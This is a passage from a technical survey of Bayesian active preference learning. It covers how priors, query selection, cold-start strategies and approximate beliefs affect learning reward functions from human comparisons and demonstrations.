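A flat prior is a good tradeoff with three candidate reward functions, but less so with a million, where every user has to supply about 20 bits of information. Most people's preferences are also fairly predictable. Almost nobody wants a robot to spill coffee, but a learner that starts from a flat prior has to ask questions to learn this.

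A flat prior is not neutral either, and can predict people's choices less accurately than random guessing. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested an uninformed prior on seven sets of real choices, mostly from surveys about transport and shopping. The prior was a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight, so it favoured no direction. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it predicted 25.8% of them correctly in a Swiss survey about trains, cars and a proposed underground maglev, compared with 35% for random guessing. For trips around London, it predicted 21.6% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

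Arcanjo and colleagues explain that averaging predictions over such a prior favours options with extreme attributes, even though nobody specified that preference. With randomly drawn weights, the slowest and cheapest option is often either the best or the worst, while a middling option is seldom the best.

### Priors from demonstrations

A demonstration carries more information than a comparison, so it is natural to start with one. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, proposed using demonstrations to learn a coarse prior and then refining it with active queries. The fuller account of this method, called DemPref, is by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Its starting belief is

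$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\, \exp\Big(\beta_D\; w \cdot \sum_{j} \phi(\xi_j)\Big)$$

where $P(w)$ is a flat prior, the $\xi_j$ are the demonstrations and $\phi(\xi_j)$ lists the features of each one. Weights that give the demonstrated behaviour a high reward gain probability. The rationality parameter for demonstrations, $\beta_D$, sets how much. Bıyık and colleagues used 0.02 in most experiments, which treats demonstrations as weak evidence.

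Tests of the method used three simulated tasks: driving a car, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. A planner produced the demonstrations from a known reward, and a simulated user then answered 25 queries. With one demonstration and 10 queries, the learner got as close to the true reward weights as it did without a demonstration after 30 queries on the driving task, 35 on the landing task and 20 on the arm task. The learner chose its queries by volume removal, the criterion that preceded EIG in this line of work, so a demonstration may save a different number of queries under EIG.

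More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one on the landing task, and on the driving task in the early stages. On the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the arm demonstrations, which left the prior more concentrated and further from the truth. The formula adds up the features of all the demonstrations in the exponent, as if each were independent evidence, so if they share a flaw, each one makes the learner more certain that the flawed behavior is what the person wants.

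People's demonstrations have such shared flaws. Bıyık and colleagues cite a driving study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. In their own study, 15 people steered a real robot arm by keyboard, and many found it hard. When the robot learned only from five of these demonstrations, it sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that, in a new layout, it did not try to reach the goal. Participants preferred the robot that had learned from one demonstration and 15 queries.

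The paper also has a theorem that collecting demonstrations before queries yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration gives the same information whenever it is collected, but queries chosen afterwards can make use of it. For several queries, the proof assumes that picking the best next query each time after the demonstrations does better than the sequence chosen without them, which one-step planning does not guarantee. In simulations with 15 queries and an ideal demonstration, putting the demonstration first was consistently better by a small margin.

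The theorem defines information under the learner's own model, in which people demonstrate their true reward with some random error. It guarantees nothing when a demonstration is misleading. Starting with a misleading demonstration does harm, because the learner then chooses every later query using the belief it produced.

### Shaping the prior

The standard method starts with the full belief inferred from demonstrations and uses queries to correct it. Merker and colleagues instead correct the belief before the first query, and only for the features on which the demonstrations are likely to be misleading.

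The robot first sorts the features into three groups. A test based on the variance in the demonstrations, which the same group developed earlier, picks out the poorly taught ones. To find the irrelevant ones, the robot asks a language model, GPT-5.2, ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and goes by the majority. It then fits a normal distribution to the demonstration-based belief and edits it:

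- For well-taught features, it keeps the average weight and the spread that the demonstrations gave.
- For poorly taught features, it discards both and makes the prior flat.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the weight on zero and makes the prior narrow, and the more votes the language model cast for irrelevance, the narrower it is.

EIG then favours queries that differ on the poorly taught features, where most of the uncertainty now lies.

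The simulated tests used two scenes in which a robot arm carries an object over a cluttered table. In one it carries a utensil near a stove and a person, and in the other a coffee cup near a laptop and a person. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distractors, such as the distance to a banana. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations and ignored one or two of the relevant features. There are four ways to ignore one feature and six ways to ignore two, which makes 20 configurations over the two scenes. Each configuration was run with five random seeds. A method's score was the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest.

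Averaged over the 20 configurations, the shaped prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after 5 queries and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gap, 30.8%, occurred after 4 queries in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Shrinking only the irrelevant features improved on the standard method but fell short of the full one, so much of the full method's gain comes from discarding misleading evidence about poorly taught features. The normal approximation does not explain the gain, because using it alone gave worse results than the standard method. Another version kept the original belief and instead chose queries by their EIG about the poorly taught features. It also learned more slowly than the version with the shaped prior, so directing questions at the right features was less effective than also correcting the learner's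 belief about them.

The shaped prior depends on the diagnosis. If the robot wrongly marks a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discards good evidence and resets that weight to zero. This happened in the coffee scene with the height above the table, and the robot did worse than a version with the correct diagnosis until answers replaced the lost information. The opposite error is probably worse, though the experiments do not isolate it. If the robot marks a relevant feature as irrelevant, it starts out confident that the weight is near zero, and EIG then steers questions away from the mistake. The method does not revise its diagnosis as answers arrive.

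The three-reward example has the same asymmetry. Suppose the 49-49-2 belief came from demonstrations, and the engineer suspects that the person was not thinking about the stove. Flattening the belief makes the learner ask query 2 first. If the suspicion is wrong and the person has reward A, query 2 still moves the learner about half as far toward the truth as query 1 would have. If the suspicion is right and the engineer ignores it, the learner asks query 1 for its first three to five questions.

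A study with 12 people tested the shaped prior on the coffee scene. Each participant answered ten queries on each of two tasks, under all four combinations of standard or shaped prior, with or without an explanation. The explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about and included a request to focus on it. Both the shaped prior and the explanation significantly raised the reward of the learned behaviour. Each gave about the same benefit alone, and using both raised the reward further. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer, while the choice of prior had no detectable effect on effort.

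These results show what shaping can do under favourable conditions. A simulated teacher supplied the flawed demonstrations, the researchers told participants which four objectives to pursue, and the robot received the correct diagnosis in every condition. The study therefore did not test whether the method works when real people have lapses or when its own diagnosis is wrong.

Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a toy kitchen setup with obstacles and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method did not recover within ten queries, and its best-ranked paths still took the knife substantially closer to the cat than those from the shaped prior. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, all the methods did about equally well, including random querying. The pool contained many comparisons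 between paths that differed in blade direction, so almost any method would find useful ones.

### Priors from other people and from language models

An engineer who has no demonstrations can base the prior on other users. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, did this for an AI assistant that has to learn how a user likes questions answered, such as with worked examples, in plain language or in clinical detail. The system uses complete profiles of simulated users to learn which preferences go together, and then asks a new user five questions. Because the preferences are correlated, it can also use each answer to update its beliefs about preferences it never asks about.

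Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time by the benchmark's measure, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). Bose and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the learned prior accounted for most of the gain. Choosing questions adaptively saved about one further question per conversation. A good prior helped more than good question selection here, but only because the new users came from the same simulated population as the old ones.

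A new product has no earlier users to learn from, so Arcanjo and colleagues asked whether a language model can replace them. They describe the choice and the user to the model and ask for quantities it can reason about, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. A formula converts the replies into average weights. They set the spread around these averages themselves, using the same value for every weight and dataset.

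Before the learner had seen any choices, this prior beat the uninformed one on all seven datasets, by 5 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The larger gains are partly due to how badly the uninformed prior did. On the London trips, for instance, the new prior got 61.9% right, 40 points above the uninformed prior and 37 above guessing.

The language model's prior lost its accuracy advantage after a single observed choice on three of the datasets. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 points remained at the end, and on the last dataset it fell to between 1 and 3 points. The advantage lasted longer in log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes. By that measure, the prior was worth about as much as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. Most of its value came from the model's knowledge of the task, and details about the individual user added little on most datasets.

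A language model can help with the first prediction, and sometimes with the next few. It is less clear whether it helps a learner choose its first questions, because Arcanjo and colleagues revealed each person's choices in random order. For choosing questions, the spread of the prior matters as much as its average, and language models were poor at supplying it. When the researchers asked the model for a plausible range around each quantity, they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the learner adjusted to new evidence as fast as it did with their fixed spread. Asking the same question eight times and using the variation between replies also gave a prior that was far too narrow.

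AutoElicit, an earlier method, takes both the average and the spread from a language model. In the same tests, its log-loss before any choices was worse than the uninformed prior's on six of the seven datasets. An EIG learner that used these spreads would treat most weights as already known and seek information about the rest. It is safer to take the averages from the language model and set a wide spread by hand.

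### A worst-case bound, and why it does not cover EIG

These experiments show what particular priors did on particular tasks. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, work out more generally how much a wrong prior can reduce an agent's total reward in the worst case when it uses Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent takes a series of actions and collects a reward from each, as when a news site recommends articles to a new visitor. At each step, the agent draws one candidate from its current belief and takes the action that is best under that candidate.

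Suppose the agent takes $H$ actions, and the average rewards of the best and worst action differ by at most $B$. Compared with an agent that has the correct prior, an agent with the wrong one loses at most

$$2H^2 \cdot \text{TV} \cdot B$$

in total expected reward. TV is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The square arises in two steps. At each action, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most 2 TV, so the chance that its history differs at all is at most $2H \cdot \text{TV}$. Once the histories differ, the agent can lose up to $B$ on each of the $H$ actions.

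The bound shows that small errors in the prior do limited damage even over a short series of actions. This matters because a common argument for Bayesian methods, that even a tiny probability on the truth is enough in the long run, doesn't help when the user leaves after ten steps. However, no agent can lose more than $HB$, so the bound is informative only if TV is below $1/(2H)$. With ten steps, the prior has to be within 5% of the correct one. The 49-49-2 belief is 31% away from the uniform one, so the bound is uninformative beyond a single step.

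A tighter proof would remove little of this slack, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss grows with the square of the horizon, at about a quarter of the bound. The loss may be much smaller for typical priors.

The bound also describes an average over users drawn from the correct prior, so it can reassure a company whose prior is close to the real mix of its customers. But for a single customer with reward C, the "correct prior" puts all its probability on C. That is 98% away from the 49-49-2 belief, so the bound gives no protection.

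The result does not transfer directly to a learner that maximises EIG. The main obstacle is that the proof requires a small change in the belief to cause only a small change in the probabilities of the agent's actions. Thompson sampling meets this condition because it acts on a random draw from its belief, but a learner that always picks the question with the highest EIG can switch questions after a small change in belief if two are nearly tied. The difference between earning rewards and asking questions matters less, since the results extend to very general decision problems.

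A learner that estimates EIG from a random sample behaves less abruptly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if an agent bases each action on $n$ draws from its belief, the bound holds with an extra factor of $n$. By this argument, if a learner uses 100 sampled rewards and asks ten questions, the bound would be informative only if the learner's prior were within 0.05% of the correct one. They also analyse the knowledge gradient, which, like EIG, looks one step ahead at what the learner would find out from an action. Its factor is larger, reaching 23,000 with 100 possible actions and ten samples at each stage of the look-ahead.

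A large factor makes the guarantee weak, but the method may still perform well. In one of their simulated problems, methods that looked ahead substantially outperformed Thompson sampling. But with ten questions to ask, the designer of an EIG learner has no useful general guarantee against a bad prior, and so has to rely on choosing a good one.

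## Choosing the first queries

A wide starting belief protects users with unusual preferences, but it gives the learner little information for choosing its first questions. In image classification, well-known active learning methods have done worse than random choice during the cold start, the phase when the learner has few or no answers. An engineer may therefore want one rule for the first few questions and another for the rest.

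### What a flat belief can rank

Suppose the reward is linear and the learner's belief is the same in every direction, for instance uniform over weight vectors of length one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each answer to a pairwise query depends only on the reward gap $w \cdot \delta$, where $\delta = \phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2)$ is the difference between the two options' features.

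Every weight vector $w$ is as likely as its opposite, $-w$, which predicts the opposite answer with the same confidence. The learner therefore gives each answer a probability of one half, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit for every query. The expected answer entropy depends on $w \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the options' features. This product is the length of $\delta$ times the component of $w$ along $\delta$, and that component has the same distribution whichever way $\delta$ points. EIG therefore depends only on the length of $\delta$, which is the distance between the options in feature space, and rises with it.

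With three features, $\beta = 1$ and weight vectors of length one, the scores are as follows.

| Distance between the options | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.70 |

The learner can calculate that comparing two very different options is more informative than comparing two similar ones, but it has no basis for asking about one feature before another. In practice, the order depends on the units the engineer chose. If Alice's program measures price in dollars, two tickets can differ by hundreds on price but by only one or two on stops, so its first question compares a very cheap flight with a very expensive one, and almost anyone could have predicted her answer. If the program measured price in hundreds of dollars, stops would affect the choice of question about as much as price.

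The first answer only slightly narrows the choice of direction for the second query. The probabilities of an answer under $w$ and $-w$ add up to one, so the update moves probability between the two but leaves their total unchanged. Both have the same answer entropy for any query, so each query's expected answer entropy also stays the same. The predictive entropy falls below 1 bit unless the second query is at right angles to the first. Among equally distant pairs, the best second query is therefore any one at right angles to the first, and with 20 features there are 19 independent directions to choose from.

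Random queries do well early on partly because two random directions in a space of 20 features are usually close to perpendicular, so a random second query is nearly as well aimed as the best one. Random selection does worse mainly when it chooses pairs that are too similar.

The three-reward example shows the same thing. Under the uniform belief, query 2, which separates C from A and B, scores 0.48 bits. A query that separated B from A and C in the same way would get the same score. But query 2 yields 0.90 bits if the user's reward is C and 0.27 if it is B, and these two values would be swapped for the new query.

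### How soon active selection pays off

In 2018, Mindermann and colleagues ran simulations in which the advantage of active selection grew over time. These simulations are a clean test of early queries because the learner computed its belief exactly. In one task, the learner chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other, it moved around a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Each query offered five reward functions, and a simulated designer picked the one that led to the best behaviour in the training environment. After each of 20 queries, the researchers measured the learner's regret in 100 unseen environments.

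Active selection led to substantially lower regret than random selection, although the advantage was small at first. The learner built each query greedily, adding one reward function at a time from a pool of 100. This worked as well as searching through 10,000 random queries, so a poor search probably does not explain the small early advantage.

A separate test, with random queries and 10,000 candidate rewards, varied the number of options per query. Larger queries did better at first, and a query offering every available reward function did best on the first question, but smaller queries overtook it after as few as five questions. Repeating a question that offers every option adds little, but a small query can still be informative because it can leave out the favourite, as the one about Alice's red-eyes did. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with large queries and moving to small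 ones, but they did not test this. They also assumed that people answer large queries as accurately as small ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Later results from reward learning are mixed. Random querying did about as well as active querying in one of the kitchen tests by Merker and colleagues, while Bose and colleagues found that adaptive questioning saved about one question per conversation. Active selection did not do worse than random selection in any of these results. If the true reward is drawn from the learner's prior and the learner computes EIG exactly, the first question it chooses provides at least as much information on average as a random one.

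### Worse than random in image classification

The clearest cases of active selection doing worse than random selection come from image classification, where the learner chooses which images a person should label. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue in *Active Learning on a Budget* that the learner should ask about typical images when labels are few and about unusual or confusing ones when labels are many.

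Their theory divides the images into an easy region, with a share $p$ of the data, and a hard region. The total error after $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one is

$$p\,E(m_1) + (1-p)\,E(\alpha m_2)$$

where $E$ falls as the number of labels grows, and a small $\alpha$ means that the hard region needs more labels for the same progress. In one of their examples, $E(m) = e^{-m}$, 80% of the data is easy and $\alpha = 0.1$. Their test then favours extra labels in the easy region until there are about 4.7 labels in total, and in the hard region after that. At first a label reduces the error most where learning is quick, but the easy region soon has little error left to remove.

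Hacohen and colleagues turned this into a method called TypiClust. It first trains a network on the unlabelled images so that similar images get similar features. It then groups the images into clusters and requests a label for the most typical image in each of the largest clusters that have no labels yet. With ten labels chosen this way, a classifier that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That was 39.4 percentage points higher than with ten random labels.

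The later results of Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, include BALD, which applies the EIG criterion to a neural network. They also include ProbCover, which picks images so that as many others as possible lie close to a labelled one. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Labelled images | Random | BALD | ProbCover |
|---|---|---|---|
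| 200 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 35.1 |
| 8,000 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| 30,000 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 87.1 |

With 200 labels, the information criterion did slightly worse than random selection, and the coverage method did clearly better. With 30,000 labels, only the information criterion beat random selection.

One possible cause is that a network trained on a few images estimates its own uncertainty badly. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by training a separate network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and choosing the images it was uncertain about. With few labels, this did even worse than the ordinary uncertainty methods. Better uncertainty estimates therefore do not fix uncertainty sampling, but the result is weaker evidence about EIG. An image that confuses a fully trained network would be hard to classify even if the right model were known, and EIG subtracts that kind of uncertainty.

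Chen, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Making Your First Choice*, blame the selected images, which come from too few classes and include many outliers. In a set of tissue images with nine classes, BALD's first 13 images covered only three classes, while 13 random ones covered seven on average. With 499 images, BALD scored 92.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, against 96.4 for random selection. When the researchers used the true labels to force an even spread over the classes, BALD's score rose to 95.8, so most of its shortfall came from missing classes.

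These results may not carry over to reward learning. An image classifier has to learn what its classes look like, and it may not detect that a class is missing until it has seen an example. A learner with a linear reward starts with a list of features, and an exact flat belief already steers its second query away from the first. The results are more relevant to a neural network reward model, which also has to learn its features and can only approximate its belief.

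### Finding the point to switch

If the best strategy changes as answers accumulate, the learner needs a rule for when to switch. The simplest is to switch after a fixed number of steps. *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (Doucet, Estermann and colleagues, 2024) uses TypiClust for the first few steps and then margin sampling, which picks images whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probability. Doucet and colleagues found that the switch should come early when the classifier starts from a pretrained network.

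A fixed number that suits one task may not suit another, so Hacohen and Weinshall proposed a test called SelectAL that uses the labels collected so far. It separately tries removing a small share of them (5% in the experiments) from the most typical examples, the least typical and a random selection. It retrains the classifier after each removal and checks which one lowers accuracy most. If it is the removal of typical examples, the learner should ask for more of them. In the experiments, SelectAL chose the low-budget strategy for three rounds, random selection for one and the high-budget strategy from then on.

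Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, could not reproduce these results. Their version of SelectAL gave inconsistent estimates of when to switch and performed much worse than the original paper reported. They had no access to the original code, so a difference in implementation may be responsible. The test would also be hard to use in reward learning, because 5% of fewer than 20 answers is less than one answer, and the learner would need to hold some answers back to measure accuracy.

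Bae and colleagues avoid a sudden switch by combining uncertainty with coverage. Their method gives a set $S$ of labelled images the score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\, \max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x')$$

where $U(x_n)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about image $x_n$, and $k_\sigma$ measures how similar that image is to the nearest labelled one. The learner adds the image that raises the score most. Two adjustments shift the balance over time:

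- The method corrects the classifier's confidence against some of the labels. A poor classifier then reports nearly the same uncertainty for every image, so only coverage distinguishes between them.
- The radius $\sigma$ within which one image can stand for another shrinks as labels accumulate. Each label then covers little beyond its own image, and uncertainty decides.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the combined method beat random selection by 5.5 points with few labels and by 2.1 with many. Margin sampling was 0.3 points worse than random with few labels and 1.1 better with many. A pure coverage method was 4.1 points better than random with few labels and 2.2 worse with many. The combined method needed its adjustments, because with fixed settings it did worse than pure coverage with few labels and worse than margin sampling with many.

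Like the flat belief described above, the corrected classifier rates many possible questions as about equally informative, so an engineer can choose among them by coverage without giving up much expected information. A reward learner could combine expected information and coverage in the same way, using EIG to measure uncertainty and the angle between feature differences to measure similarity. But Bae and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

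Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, try to explain why the best strategy changes. They start from a bound on a classifier's error that has separate terms for the error on the labelled images, the mismatch between labelled and unlabelled images, the complexity of the model and the number of labels. In the first, data-driven phase, the mismatch matters most and typical images help. In a transition phase, the learner gains most by covering more of the feature space. In the final, model-driven phase, most of the remaining gain comes from correcting errors near the boundaries between classes, and uncertainty sampling works best.

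They located the changes by fitting line segments to measurements taken during learning.

| Dataset | Transition phase starts | Model-driven phase starts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 labels | 8,300 labels |
| CIFAR-100 | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained features | 700 | 11,000 |
| Skin lesions | 7,000 | 10,000 |

Pretraining moved the first change on CIFAR-100 from 6,700 labels to 700, which supports Doucet and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks should switch early. The number of phases is less certain. Machnio and colleagues chose three segments for simplicity, although their statistical criterion for comparing fits kept improving up to five, the most they tried. They also showed that switching strategies at the detected points beats keeping one strategy throughout. But they found those points by analysing completed runs, so the test does not show that a learner could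 find them in time.

The label counts themselves mean little for a reward learner that will get 10 or 20 answers. For a linear reward, the number of features is a better guide, because it takes that many questions to cover every independent direction once.

### Warm starts

Another way to shorten the cold start is to train the model before anyone has answered a question. Merker and colleagues did this with demonstrations and a shaped prior. Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025), in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, use only the items to be compared, such as bank clients, footballers or countries. Their procedure has four steps:

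1. Find the first principal component of the data, which is the weighted sum of the features that varies most across the items.
2. Draw pairs of items, favouring those that this single score describes well, and label the item with the higher score as the preferred one.
3. Train a classifier on these made-up answers to predict which of two items a person would prefer.
4. Ask for real answers about the pairs the classifier is least sure of, and continue training on those.

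Before receiving any real answers, the classifier correctly predicted between 78.7% and 87.1% of preferences on the five datasets. A more elaborate initialisation based on two other ways of summarising the data did worse on three datasets and slightly better on two. The pretrained learner then received between 50 and 800 answers from a simulated person with Bradley-Terry noise. In results averaged over 40 runs, it was consistently more accurate than two learners without pretraining, one using random queries and the other using uncertainty sampling.

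The comparison does not show how much active selection contributed, because no learner combined pretraining with random queries. The pretrained learner started near 80%, so pretraining alone may account for most of the early advantage.

The procedure also relies on many social and economic measures rising together. In these datasets, the direction of greatest variation is therefore often close to what people mean by a better credit record or a higher standard of living. The paths a robot happens to produce don't have this property. If they vary most in speed, the first principal component will mostly measure speed, whether or not the user cares about it. The component also doesn't indicate which end of its scale people prefer, and choosing the wrong end would turn 85% accuracy into 15%.

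Made-up answers can also make the learner overconfident. The procedure generates roughly 1 to 100 per item, depending on its settings, so 1,000 items could produce 100,000 made-up answers before the first real one. A Bayesian learner that weighted them the same as real answers would start out almost certain and have the problems of a confident wrong prior. An engineer who adapts the method for EIG should give made-up answers far less weight than real ones.

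### When the pool holds nothing worth comparing

So far we have assumed that the learner's pool contains some useful queries. In reinforcement learning, the pool usually consists of recordings of the agent's own behaviour. For example, the 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues took pairs of clips from the policy it was training and asked people about the pairs it was most uncertain about.

Clips from an untrained policy make a poor pool of queries. A simulated robot that has not learned to walk mostly twitches and falls over, and people have little basis for preferring one fall to another. The table of distances shows that when two clips are close together, halving the distance between them divides the EIG by about four. If the most different clips in the pool are only 0.5 apart, no pair has an EIG above about 0.015 bits, so better selection cannot help much. At that rate, the learner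 needs nearly 70 answers to gain one bit.

Training the policy makes the behaviour in the clips more competent, but it can also make the clips less varied, because the agent trains on the reward it has learned so far and its behaviour reflects its current belief. Mindermann and colleagues note that clips from such a policy are guesses at the best behaviour, whereas their own method can also ask about behaviour that is clearly not the best.

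In the three-reward example, a robot trained under the 49-49-2 belief would produce fast paths and smooth paths that all pass the stove at about the same distance. Query 2 would not be in the pool, so neither EIG nor random selection could select it. Contradictory answers to repeated uses of query 1 could still raise the probability of C, but the learner could not confirm C with a direct question.

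One remedy is to let the agent explore before the first question. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) first rewards the agent for reaching a wide variety of states, so that the first clips differ from one another. This exploration requires no human answers, but the clips may differ in ways that nobody cares about.

With a planner or simulator, the engineer can instead generate behaviour from many different reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues drew 100 reward functions at random and computed in advance how an agent would behave under each. They argue that people can judge such behaviour more easily than random movement, because each example is the best behaviour for some reward. Since the sample does not depend on the learner's belief, it can include behaviour that is unlikely to be wanted under that belief. Sadigh and colleagues synthesised the trajectories for each question directly.

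Neither approach helps with a feature that the training environment lacks. If the robot trains in a kitchen without a stove, every path scores the same on distance from the stove, so no comparison of those paths can reveal that the user has reward C. The engineer has to change the environment, which Mindermann and colleagues suggest as future work.

### Openings and switching rules

An engineer has four main ways to choose the first questions.

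| Opening | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | a varied pool | many pairs are too similar to be informative |
| Diverse pairs, far apart and in different directions | features with sensible units | very different options can have obvious answers |
| A few large queries | a person who can compare many options | they reveal the favourite but little about the rest |
| A pretrained model or informative prior | data related to what people want | a wrong start misdirects later questions |

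A learner with a linear reward, a flat prior and exact inference doesn't need a separate method for choosing its first queries. Maximising EIG already tends to select pairs that are far apart, and after the first answer it selects pairs that differ in a new direction. The engineer's time is better used on the units of the features and the pool of queries. A separate method is more useful when the learner can only approximate its belief, as with a neural network, or when the engineer doubts the prior.

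The distance argument also suggests a simple check for when to switch. After each answer, the engineer can compare the EIG of each query in the pool with the distance between its two options. As long as distance predicts the scores almost perfectly, the belief adds nothing to the ranking, and the engineer can choose among distant pairs by coverage without losing expected information. Once equally distant pairs receive clearly different scores, the belief has started to favour some directions. These may still be the wrong directions, since a confident but wrong prior also produces clear differences, even before the first answer.

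Random questions offer some protection against such a prior. Suppose the user's reward is C, the learner starts from the 49-49-2 belief, and its first question happens to be query 2. The user answers "left" with 90% probability, and that answer raises the learner's probability for C from 2% to 16%. The learner then asks query 1 once and returns to query 2, so two of its first three questions are the useful one. If it had used EIG from the start, it would have asked query 1 three to five times first. If the user's reward is A or B instead, the random question loses about half a bit of information, or roughly one wasted question.

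If the learner initially gives C a probability of 0.0001, a "left" answer to query 2 raises that only to 0.0009. The learner then goes back to query 1, so one lucky opening question changes little.

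## Representing the belief in large reward models

In the three-reward example, the learner stores its belief as three numbers. A neural network reward model has millions or billions of parameters, so the learner cannot assign a probability to every setting of them. Instead, it approximates its belief and computes expected information gain (EIG) from the approximation. This adds an error that does not come from the prior, because a reward function can be fairly probable under the exact belief but missing from the approximation used to score queries.

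### Samples from the posterior

The usual way to approximate the belief over a linear reward with a handful of features is to sample weight vectors. In their 2024 work on batches of queries, Biyik and colleagues draw 1,000 of them with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a random step from its current weight vector, and accepts or rejects the step according to how well the new vector fits the prior and the answers so far. Over many steps, it visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. With a linear reward and a flat prior over a ball, the posterior has a single peak, so the algorithm is unlikely to get stuck in one region and miss another, but a single peak is not guaranteed when the reward is a neural network.

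Even a perfect sampler can miss a group of reward functions. If the group has probability $s$ under the belief, then $M$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-s)^M$.

| Draws | 10% group missing | 1% group missing | 0.1% group missing | Largest possible EIG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 95% | 99.5% | 2.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.004% | 37% | 10.0 bits |

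With 100 draws from the learner's belief, a group of reward models holding 1% of the probability is missing 37% of the time. When it is missing, any query that is useful only because of that group has an estimated information gain of exactly zero.

Errors in the other direction also occur. Suppose the belief assigns 1% probability to reward C and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The exact EIG of query 2, the one about the stove, is then 0.025 bits. A learner with 100 draws estimates it as zero 37% of the time, gets it right 37% of the time, and overestimates it by a factor of about two or more the remaining 26% of the time.

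If the learner keeps the same 100 draws and only changes their weights, a missing reward stays missing whatever the person answers. If it draws a new sample after each answer, the reward has another chance to appear, and a better chance if the answers have favoured it.

The last column of the table is $\log_2 M$. A sample of $M$ rewards is itself a belief with at most $M$ candidates, so its entropy is at most $\log_2 M$ bits, and no query can be expected to remove more than that. This limit hardly matters for a single pairwise query, which yields at most one bit anyway, but it does matter for demonstrations and batches of questions. Ten pairwise questions could yield up to 10 bits, but a learner with five sampled rewards can never estimate more than about 2.3 bits. As its estimate approaches that limit, further questions appear to add almost nothing.

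### Gaussian processes

A linear reward is sometimes too simple. In the mini-golf task that Bıyık and colleagues used in their work on Gaussian processes, a robot arm hits a ball towards eight targets that the user values differently. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, whereas a reward that can be any smooth function needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

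A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly normal, and a kernel sets how closely the rewards of two trajectories are related:

$$k(\Psi_i, \Psi_j) = e^{-\theta \lVert \Psi_i - \Psi_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Psi_i$ lists the features of trajectory $i$, and a larger $\theta$ makes the kernel decrease faster with the distance between two trajectories' features. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a correction from this kernel to fix the reward of one arbitrary trajectory at zero.

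After some comparisons, the exact posterior is no longer normal, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. The learner finds the most probable rewards for the trajectories it has asked about, measures how sharply the posterior falls away from that peak, and uses a normal distribution with the same centre and curvature. A slower alternative, expectation propagation, is more accurate.

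For any new query, the learner has a normal distribution over the reward gap, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the person's answer reflects the gap plus normal noise of variance $2\sigma^2$. The learner therefore predicts that the person will choose the first option with probability $\Phi(m/\sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected answer entropy is an average over a single normal variable, so the learner can compute both parts of the EIG without sampling reward functions.

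This avoids the sampling gap, but the estimates now depend on $\theta$. Suppose the learner has determined the reward of one trajectory exactly, and a second trajectory is at distance 2 from it. Ignoring the correction, the learner keeps 99.97% of its initial variance about the second reward if $\theta = 1$, but only 55% if $\theta = 0.1$. If $\theta$ is too small, the learner becomes confident about behaviour that nobody has compared, and selecting questions by EIG leads it to ask about other behaviour instead.

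Gaussian processes are also hard to scale. The covariance matrix gains two rows with every comparison, and Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number of features to limit computation. Their method is therefore poorly suited to judging long texts.

### Ensembles

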